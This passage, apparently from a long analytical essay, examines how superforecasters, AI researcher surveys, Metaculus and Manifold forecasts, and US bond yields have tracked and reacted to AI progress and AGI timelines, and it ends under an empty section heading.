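The averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Superforecasters predicted less change than experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate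 on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

More recent forecasts were also too low. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as their predictions for the next six months usually came true within six to 18 months.

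| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Outcomes fell within Todd's stated ranges for three of his five formal forecasts. For the other two, on LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. The aggressive *AI 2027* scenario did well, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described, but its revenue forecast was still too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

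The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

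Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes them seem to predict slower progress than they did. If AI reaches a score of 60% in June, a forecast of 50% by December is already known to be too low, but nobody can call a forecast of 90% too high until December. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may turn out to be too high, and he names it as the one place where he may have been too optimistic.

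A set of forecasts for the end of 2025 did much better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was lower than the median here, even though his was for a year later, so some forecasters expected much faster progress than he did.

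Forecasters also disagreed within groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, although the group's median forecast was low.

### What low forecasts say about updating

A forecast that turns out too low may have started too low, even if the forecaster updated it correctly. Suppose someone forecasts a benchmark score of 20%, raises the forecast to 35% after a strong new model comes out, and then sees a result of 60%. The update was in the right direction, but whether 15 points was too little depends on how much evidence the new model provided at the time. If 15 points was the right amount, the error came from the original 20%.

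The time horizon forecasts are better evidence of underreaction, because the trend was public before anyone answered. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from a starting value of 1.5 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. The 80% horizon would have reached 5.8 hours if it had doubled every 131 days, the rate METR had found for the 50% horizon since 2023. Even the slower trend since 2019 would have produced 3.7 hours.

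On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The medians suggest that panelists gave little weight to the faster growth of the previous two or three years. They may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and one large jump does not prove them wrong.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress in 2022 and again in 2025 probably did not learn enough from the first error. The second error counts more strongly against them if it was independent of the first. If the errors on ten AI questions have a correlation of 0.8, the ten together provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent questions, since one burst of progress can exceed all ten forecasts. A well-calibrated group would then underestimate progress on nearly every question in some periods and overestimate it in others.

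Counting years makes more sense than counting benchmarks. Suppose an unbiased group has a 50% chance of forecasting too low in any given year, and a group with a slow bias has an 80% chance. Three low forecasts in a row then have a likelihood ratio of 1.6³, or 4.1, in favour of bias, which raises a 50% suspicion of bias to 80%. This is substantial evidence, but there is still a one-in-five chance that the group was unbiased and AI had three unusually fast years. The evidence is weaker if the years aren't independent, and a single new training method can speed up progress in several of them.

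The same correction applies when comparing groups. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four AI results two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. With a correlation of 0.8, the corrected ratio is about 3.4 to 1. This ratio is also weak evidence about their views on more distant questions, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

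Past misses are a reason to give fast progress more probability while still allowing for a slowdown. Bringing every date forward by a fixed amount would permanently build the recent pace into the forecast. Todd made a more targeted correction by giving the faster trend more weight after results continued to follow it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Most AI researchers do not take part in forecasting tournaments, but AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them repeatedly since 2016. The surveys ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

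| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The median date moved by one year in the six years to 2022 and then by 13 years in 14 months, a comparison Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those 14 months. Researchers might have been catching up after underreacting to earlier progress, or they might have overreacted to two famous products. We can't tell which from the dates alone. A 13-year shift may also require only a modest change in probability. If the combined forecast gives about one percentage point to each year near its median, raising the probability of arrival by 2047 by 13 points moves the median 13 years earlier.

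The surveys also ask when machines will be able to do every occupation. In 2023 the answer was 2116, decades later than the date for every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the 2022 answer as 2164. The expected wait fell by similar proportions in the two forecasts, by 37% for tasks (from 38 years to 24) and by 35% for occupations (from 142 years to 93). Counting the change in years makes the occupation forecast look far more volatile, because its date moved by 48 years while the task date moved by 13.

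The form of the question matters too. AI Impacts asked a random half of respondents how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the 1,714 curves to get the 2047 date. Someone who gave a 30% chance within 40 years never stated a median date, so it came from the fitted curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

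These choices make 2047 a poor guide to exactly when researchers expect the milestone, but they matter less for the change since 2022. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the surveys keep the questions almost identical and include both forms each time. A bias that added twenty years to the answers in both surveys would not affect the difference between them.

Comparisons between different survey series lack this protection. A 2019 survey by other researchers changed the definition of the milestone, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the 2019 data with the main series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes expert surveys as showing a consistent shift towards earlier dates, but the first two dates it gives move later, from around mid-century in a survey by Müller and Bostrom to 2061 in the 2016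 AI Impacts survey. Those two surveys used different definitions and asked different people, so their dates don't show a trend in either direction.

### A change of mind or a change of respondents

Some of the 13-year change could come from surveying different people, even though the questions were identical. For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 15% took part.

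Suppose one group of researchers gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2047, another gives 35%, and nobody changes their mind between two surveys. If the first group's share of respondents rises from 40% to 60%, the average probability rises from 45% to 50%. If each later year adds one percentage point to the average probability of arrival, the median moves five years earlier, from 2052 to 2047.

AI Impacts found that people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than others and were 84% as likely as the average person to respond. If the four added venues attracted more of them, the median would move earlier for that reason alone. AI Impacts reports that answers about extinction risk stayed similar with the wider pool, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show that the same holds for dates. Comparing only researchers who published at the original two conferences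 would be a good check, and surveying the same individuals again would be a better one.

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to survey experts repeatedly. In the spring 2026 survey, the broad milestone was an AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

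Those dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. The experts' 50% chance of arrival by 2050 therefore becomes about 40% without that assumption. They gave 2065 as the date for a 75% chance under the same assumption, so a rough calculation puts the date for a 50% chance overall at around 2057. The dates are also for when most panelists would agree that the milestone had arrived, which could be later than the arrival itself.

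The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel again how much AI will affect society by 2040, repeating a question from summer 2025. Answers use a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

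The shift came from the same people changing their minds, but it was small for nine months of rapid progress. It can't be converted into years, because someone can expect AI to have a greater effect by 2040 without changing their date for the broad milestone. Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17 levels.

Some individual answers moved more than the averages, in both directions. 74% of members stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. Some of those who moved further had probably reconsidered the evidence. Others may have answered a hard question differently because they no longer remembered their reasoning from the previous summer. If such inconsistency is equally likely to raise or lower an answer, it could account for nearly all the large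 downward moves and a similar number of upward ones. That would leave news about AI to explain large upward moves by only about 4% of the panel, along with some of the smaller changes.

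## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets after major releases

A forecasting platform takes forecasts every day, so its record could show how far the forecast date moved in the week after a release and whether it later moved back. Surveys months or years apart cannot separate the effect of one release from everything else in between. Metaculus, one such platform, has collected forecasts since 2020 on two often-confused questions about artificial general intelligence.

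### The two Metaculus questions

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) wrote the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single system has to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily. It has to converse well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, a award for chatbots that imitate people. It has to score at least 90% on sentences that test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. It also has to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission exam, working from pictures of the pages. Finally, it has to explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 news article, adds that the system must be able to explain how it works.

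Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder test. The system has to get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. Participants can send images and audio as well as text, according to the copy of the rules on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system also needs expertise in many subjects and enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from written instructions.

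Neither question is about whether AI can do anyone's job. A system could pass the four tests for weak AGI without having general ability, and a far more capable system might not count because nobody had tried it on Montezuma's Revenge. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave that game as a reason to bet against. Both dates also refer to when the public learns of the system, which could be later than when it first exists, as Chris_Leong points out in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023).

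### The record from 2020 to late 2026

The table below combines archived copies of the question pages with figures people quoted at the time. The Decoder gives the earliest weak date, the strict date for early 2022 and both dates for mid-2023. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, recorded both dates a month before ChatGPT's release, and Chris_Leong recorded them ten days after GPT-4's. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the strict dates for the start of 2025 and January 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* gives the strict date for February 2026, and another Longterm Wiki page gives it for March. A dash means there is no dated figure.

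| Date of forecast | Nearby event | Weak question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Before GPT-3 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | After GPT-3 | 2032 | — |
| October 2021 | | 2047 | — |
| Early April 2022 | Before the jump of April 2022 | 2042 | About 2057 |
| Later in April 2022 | After the jump | 2036 | — |
| 31 October 2022 | Before ChatGPT | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early March 2023 | After ChatGPT, before GPT-4 | — | — |
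| 24 March 2023 | After GPT-4 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| By July 2023 | | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early December 2024 | Before o3 | — | — |
| Around 1 January 2025 | After OpenAI announced o3 | October 2026 | July 2031 |
| 22 February 2025 | | — | April 2030 |
| 18 July 2025 | Before GPT-5 | 2 May 2027 | — |
| 31 August 2025 | After GPT-5 | 19 April 2027 | — |
| Around 1 November 2025 | Before Claude Opus 4.5 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
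| Late January 2026 | After Claude Opus 4.5 | — | November 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | After Claude Opus 4.6 | — | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | — | September 2032 |
| July or October 2026 | Before METR's assessment of Anthropic | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | After METR's assessment | — | April 2030 |

Gaps in the data make it impossible to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4. Between October 2022 and March 2023, the weak date moved earlier by about three years and the strict date by about seven. A comment in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* mentions a strict date of 2038 and a weak date 11 years earlier. The comment is undated, but both dates fall between the October and March forecasts, so they may show where the forecasts stood soon after ChatGPT's release.

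In February 2025 the strict question's median was 4 April 2030. It then shifted later by more than three and a half years, but by November 2026 it was back at 15 April 2030. The passage of time alone would have made the median later. In February 2025 the community gave a 25% chance of arrival by 10 October 2026 and a 75% chance by April 2038. With no other change, reaching October 2026 without an announcement would have moved the median to about spring 2034. The return to April 2030 therefore required news that brought the date about four years closer.

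The same effect explains much of the lengthening in 2025. If the first 25% was spread evenly over the months to October 2026, waiting until late January 2026 would have moved the median to about July 2032, almost two thirds of the way to the November 2033 that Wiblin reports. Some of the rest may have come from evidence that later weakened. Wiblin argued in January that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think, which companies could not afford to keep increasing. He partly withdrew the argument in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), because Redwood Research had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks was holding steady at around 3% of the cost of human labour. A forecaster who moved their timeline later after the first analysis and earlier after the second could have responded correctly both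 times.

The dates for the two questions also moved by very different amounts in 2026. Between November 2025 and the undated copy from July or October, the strict date moved 31 months earlier, while the weak date moved only six weeks. Metaculus users may have thought that AI could already pass most of the weak tests, and that the remaining wait depended on someone building a single system and running it on all four. If so, news about capability would have little effect on the weak date, which would make it a poor measure of how forecasters reacted to the year's releases.

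### The jump of April 2022

In April 2022, readers of a discussion forum noticed that the weak question's median had dropped about six years, to 2036. Google had just published its paper on the PaLM language model, one of several papers that impressed researchers that spring. The number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month, with about 60 of the newcomers arriving within a few days. The new median was still later than the 2032 that the community had given in August and November 2020, before its forecast drifted to 2047.

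One explanation was that forecasters had updated on real news. A forum user suggested that the date moved later during 2021 because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, then earlier because PaLM looked like its equivalent. The passage of time could explain only a year or two of the 15-year rise. In the comments on Chris_Leong's post, gwern described the same reversal in the strict question but could not think of an event that would explain why it came around December 2021. Gwern thought 2021 had provided strong evidence that larger models kept getting better, which should have moved the date earlier.

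Other readers suspected that the forecast had moved more because new people had joined than because existing forecasters had changed their minds. Alarmed forum posts about the papers were circulating, and a widely read blog had drawn attention to them. The newcomers might have formed their own views after reading the papers, or they might have followed the crowd. A commenter who raised both possibilities was unsure what to think, because the question was emotionally charged and offered no money for accurate forecasts.

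The six-year move required only a modest change in probability. Partway through the drop, when the median was 2039, the community gave a 30% chance of arrival by 2030. The 20 percentage points between that and the median were spread over nine years, or about 2.2 points a year. At that rate, a forecast with a median of 2042 implies a 37% chance of arrival by 2036. Raising 37% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 1.7, which is not an extreme response to several strong papers.

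New users could also have produced the drop without anyone changing their mind, but only if their forecasts counted for more than older ones. The 70 newcomers made up about 20% of all forecasters. With equal weights, the combined probability of arrival by 2036 would have reached only 49%, even if every newcomer had been certain of it. If the newcomers' more recent forecasts had carried 40% of the total weight, an average probability of 70% among them would have been enough to reach 50%.

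Recency weighting gives newcomers this kind of influence. Metaculus users quote a rule of thumb that a question with n forecasters needs about √n new forecasts for its community prediction to change substantially. For 300 forecasters that is about 17, and 60 people had just arrived. The strict question now has 1,900 forecasters, but it would still take only about 44 new forecasts, or 2% of that number. The weighting is useful because many people never return to revise their old forecasts, but it also means that a small group following the same news can move the published date by years.

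Metaculus could distinguish between the readings by recalculating the median using only people who had forecast before April 2022 and revised afterwards. Without that calculation, the best evidence is that the median kept falling, to 2028 by the end of October, a month before ChatGPT. A brief panic would more likely have faded. But more strong models came out that summer, so the later fall doesn't prove that the April move was the right size.

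### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The choice of forecasters can matter more than any release. In October 2022, when the strict Metaculus date was 2040, superforecasters in the tournament that Hadshar describes gave a median of 2060 for a similar system that did not need robotic skills, which was probably an easier test. The tournament's experts gave 2046. If superforecasters had replaced even a small share of Metaculus users, the community date could have moved several years later without any news.

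The questions also give people little reason to keep their forecasts up to date. Both stay open until the end of 2199 unless a system meets the criteria first, so a user may wait decades for a final score. The AGI question received only three comments in the month before the April 2022 jump. Metaculus users cannot make money by correcting a mistake, as traders can, although Wiblin calls the site a prediction market.

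As a result, some contradictions have lasted for years. A third question asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. In March 2023 its median was 42.6 months, although Chris_Leong's figures put strict AGI about eight years after weak AGI. A commenter on the post argued that a superintelligence would also have to meet the strict criteria, so it could not arrive before strict AGI. The forecasts were still in tension in 2026, when the gap between the weak and strict medians was 38 months and the superintelligence question had a median of 28. The median of a gap need not equal the gap between two medians, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for the weak question. Even so, a group that updated all three questions together would probably not have left such a large difference.

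### Extrapolating the forecasts themselves

In March 2023, Gabe M, another commenter on Chris_Leong's post, plotted each of the community's strict forecasts against the day it was made and fitted a straight line. The predicted date was moving 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. Extending the line until the predicted date matched the calendar date gave an arrival on 9 October 2025. After gwern pointed out that the predicted date had moved later in 2021 and earlier since, Gabe M refitted the line using only forecasts from 2022 onwards. On the new line, the predicted date moved 16 years earlier per year and matched the calendar date on 31 October 2023, then seven months away.

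No such system arrived on either date. A third commenter, dsj, had already noted that the data also fitted one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch, and that the choice of model can determine the answer. The later record supports dsj, since the strict date moved only about two years earlier between March 2023 and the start of 2025.

Extending a line through a group's past forecasts treats their changes of mind as if they measured AI progress. It also counts the same news twice, because the forecasters have already moved their dates in response to it, and those moves are then used to predict further ones.

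The same mistake is easy to make with the 2026 figures. From late January to mid-November, the strict date moved earlier by about 4.5 years per calendar year, and extending that trend gives an arrival around July 2027. This coincidentally matches the AI Futures Project's forecast for SAR, but the match is not evidence for that date. A line drawn from February 2025 to November 2026 is almost flat and gives an arrival in April 2030.

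### GPT-5 on Metaculus and the markets

GPT-5 is the only release with precise Metaculus figures from shortly before and after. On 18 July 2025, three weeks before the release, the median forecast for weak AGI was 2 May 2027. By 31 August, it had moved only 13 days earlier, to 19 April 2027. The 25% and 75% dates moved later by 12 and 27 days, so the forecast became slightly more spread out. These changes don't suggest that forecasters shared the public's disappointment with the model.

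Forecasters had little reason to be surprised by the release. The Metaculus community's last forecast for GPT-5's release date was 14 August (H559, 2023), and OpenAI released it on 7 August. The model's abilities were also close to the existing trend. But few people may have reconsidered the timeline question. Only 11 new forecasters joined during those six weeks, well short of the roughly 41 new forecasts needed under the rule of thumb, although existing users could also have revised their forecasts. By the start of November, the weak date had moved six months later, which could be a delayed response to GPT-5 or to something else.

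The expected date on Manifold's copy of the strict question was 2036.04 in both April and December 2025, and it had moved only to 2036.38 by April 2026. Over the same year, the Metaculus date moved several years later and then began to move back. The Manifold market had only 23 traders, so its date probably stayed the same because hardly anyone traded. The date is also an average, which the small chance of a very late arrival pulls later than the median, so it doesn't prove that Manifold's traders were more sceptical than Metaculus forecasters.

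Busier markets on Manifold give the probability that AGI will arrive by a deadline. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had 316 traders and a price of 5% in April 2025. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 had 268 traders and stood at 29% in March, close to the 25% that Metaculus gave in July for arrival by 28 December. The difference between 5% and 29% comes mostly from the definitions, since the first market requires a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Forecasting AGI* also suggests that different criteria may explain why Manifold's year-by-year AGI markets disagree with Metaculus. Two sites' reactions to a release are therefore comparable only if their questions have the same rules.

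In one Manifold market, *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025), traders bet on whether a forecaster would update. It stood at 90% in December 2025, after Kokotajlo had written that his timelines were now "a bit longer still". The market had 20 traders, and its resolution depended on how its creator interpreted such remarks.

Polymarket and Kalshi attract much more money, but most of their AI contracts concern events within weeks or months, such as which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month. The price of such a contract can collapse during a launch because a competitor's model looks better, which is little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Measuring a timeline reaction would require the price of an AGI contract just before the launch, an hour later and several weeks later. Both sites keep price histories, but nobody seems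 to have published this comparison for GPT-5 or for a 2026 release, so the size and speed of any reaction there, and how much of it reversed, remain unknown. Bond markets have far more traders, but their prices reflect AI timelines only indirectly.

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), a survey that collected predictions of benchmark scores, was still open when OpenAI announced o3. People who answered after the announcement generally expected faster progress than those who answered before it. Their greater optimism was probably not an overreaction, since the survey's overall medians turned out to be about right or too low. But different people answered before and after the announcement. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores, so the later predictions could have been higher just because more of these respondents answered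 late.

### Testing for reversal and drift

If forecasters overreact to releases, part of the first move should reverse once the excitement fades. If they underreact, the forecast should keep drifting in the same direction. The Metaculus record has four episodes with a figure for both stages:

| Episode | First move | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (weak question) | 18 years earlier by August 2020 | 15 years later by October 2021 |
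| Spring 2022 papers (weak) | 6 years earlier in April | 8 more years earlier by October |
| Weeks after o3 (strict) | 15 months earlier by late February 2025 | 38 months later by November |
| GPT-5 (weak) | 2 weeks earlier by the end of August 2025 | 6 months later by November |

Three of the four moves reversed, but the reversals don't clearly show overreaction. Only about 20 people had forecast on the weak question in early 2020, so a few newcomers could have caused the 18-year fall. The passage of time alone would have produced about half of the reversal after o3, and the first move after GPT-5 was too small to count as a reaction. The April 2022 move, the only large one involving hundreds of forecasters, continued in the same direction.

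A proper test would use a list of releases fixed in advance and track the probability of arrival by a set date instead of the median arrival date. For each release, the researcher would record the change in the first week and the change over the following three months, then check whether the two were correlated, much as in Nordhaus's test. A negative correlation would be evidence of overreaction, and a positive one would be evidence of underreaction. The researcher would have to include only people who forecast both before and after each release, and subtract the change that the passage of time alone would cause. At ten major releases a year, it would take more than eight years to collect the roughly 85 cases needed to detect a correlation of 0.3. No one appears to have published such a test for an AGI question.

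The movement theorem allows a rough check of the strict question's forecasts since February 2025. The quartiles on the archived pages imply that the probability of arrival by April 2030 was about 50% in February 2025, 33% that November, 44% in the copy from July or October 2026, and 50% again after 10 November. The squared changes add up to about 0.045. The forecast was as uncertain at the end as at the start, so a consistent forecaster would expect no movement on average over such a period. The excess suggests overreaction, but it is small, and one series of four figures is too little data to distinguish it from chance.

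*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 numeric questions that bear on the speed or safety of AI progress. Eight resolved toward faster or less safe progress than Metaculus had predicted and eight in the other direction, so there was no sign that Metaculus tends to underestimate the speed of progress. But only two results fell inside the middle 50% of the forecast, where about eight should have fallen. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would have been about 0.2%.

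Forecasts this narrow have to move a long way after a surprising result, even if forecasters respond to it correctly. A large jump after a release may therefore come from earlier overconfidence. Those 16 questions are also no guide to more recent forecasts, which Todd found have mostly been too slow.

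## Bond yields around AI model releases

Bond traders risk money on their expectations, and bond prices change every trading day. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it pays out. If investors bid up the price, the yield falls, because the payout stays the same. Economists measure small changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. For a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, a 10-basis-point fall in yield means a price rise of about 3%.

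### How expectations about AI should affect interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) shows that under standard theory, either expectation raises real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. In a January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues had argued that, given long-term real rates, either transformative AI was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong about it.

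Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use a simple model in which, roughly,

real yield = impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of an extreme outcome − effect of uncertainty

An extreme outcome is one that makes bond payments worthless to everyone, because humanity either dies out or becomes limitlessly rich. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, the yield rises by two percentage points for each extra point of expected annual growth, and by one point for each extra point in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. Uncertainty about growth lowers the yield, because people save more as a precaution.

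If investors see a 30% chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years, they will pay 30% less for a bond that pays out in 30 years, which raises its yield by about 1.2 percentage points. If the chance rises to 40%, the yield goes up by another half a percentage point. A 10-basis-point change in the yield therefore corresponds to a change of only about two percentage points in the probability.

The link between growth and interest rates is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it mostly brings new kinds of goods, for example, people may want to save for products that don't exist yet. Chow and colleagues compared countries and found higher medium-term real rates where expected growth was higher, but several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship.

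The level of yields is also a poor guide to timelines because many other things affect it. In September 2026, long-term US government yields were at their highest in years, and MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that some observers partly blamed the large volume of bonds issued to pay for AI. Such borrowing can raise yields whatever investors believe about AGI. Andrews and Farboodi therefore look at how yields change around AI news.

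### Thirty releases from four companies

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They track the yields of US Treasury bonds and of TIPS, Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Their main window runs from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They start early because outsiders often see a model before the public does. METR, for instance, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

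Yields fell on average, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and yields were still lower six weeks after it. Andrews had expected yields to rise if they moved at all, and told MIT Sloan that the result was "very, very surprising" (*What the bond market has to say about generative AI*).

Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression that lets several releases contribute to the same day's change in yields. They use two main tests to check whether chance could have produced the falls. In the permutation test, they draw 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and count how often these produce a change as extreme as the one around the real dates. In the time-shift test, they keep the release dates fixed and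 slide the yield record forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days.

The table gives p-values, each the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many maturities at once. The rows for faster and slower progress group the releases by how a Metaculus forecast moved.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each way | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
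|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with faster progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with slower progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Correcting for the choice between two windows doubles the smaller p-value. The permutation p-value becomes 0.078 for all 30 releases, which is suggestive but not strong evidence, and 0.014 for the 17 "faster" releases.

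Other news could still explain the falls in yields. GPT-4 and Claude 1, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. For the "faster" releases, the falls stayed about the same size when Andrews and Farboodi left out any single date, but leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates made them statistically insignificant. The falls at long maturities also persisted when the researchers controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of economic news, and when they drew the random dates only from days such as central bank meetings or inflation reports.

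### Sorting releases with a Metaculus forecast

Andrews and Farboodi sort the releases using the stricter of the two Metaculus questions on AGI. They count a release as good news about the rate of progress if the median arrival date moved earlier between 15 trading days before the release and 15 trading days after it, and as bad news if the date moved later. Yields fell clearly only around the good-news releases.

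Yields also tended to fall more when the median moved further towards an earlier date, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and 0.59 for twenty-year Treasuries (corrected p-value 0.003). So the Metaculus median, which a few dozen new forecasts can move, seems to reflect some of the same news as one of the world's largest markets. But when yields and forecasts were both measured over the 30 days before and after a release, the correlations shrank to about 0.25 or less and the corrected p-value rose to 0.441. Agreement with bond traders also doesn't make the forecast accurate, since forecasters and traders could be reacting to the same excitement.

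Oddly, yields didn't rise around the bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "slower" releases and 1.3 points around the "faster" ones. Nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability stayed above 95% after that.

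The passage of time is another possible explanation. With the distribution Metaculus users gave in February 2025, six weeks without arrival would alone move the median about three months later. A release that gave forecasters no new information would therefore usually count as bad news, but there would be no reason for yields to move.

### Changes from the 2025 version

The September 2025 version by Andrews and Farboodi used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, included DeepSeek among the companies, and reported median changes in yields over the 15 trading days on either side of each release. The falls were of similar size, but in the model they implied a larger change in beliefs. If no other belief changed, the average release lowered the perceived annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.208 percentage points, compared with 0.098 in the 2026 version.

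Sorting individual releases by the strict Metaculus question is new. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear shift in that forecast across their releases as a whole, while the date for weak AGI moved earlier. They added the sorting after seeing much of the data, so the low p-values for "faster" releases deserve some caution. The estimates for these releases point the same way in 2023, 2024 and 2025, which lends the result some support, though each period has few such releases.

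The 2025 version also tested whether yields moved unusually far in either direction around releases, as they should if releases bring unusually important news. The median size of the moves was normal, and only their direction was unusual.

### What a fall in yields could mean

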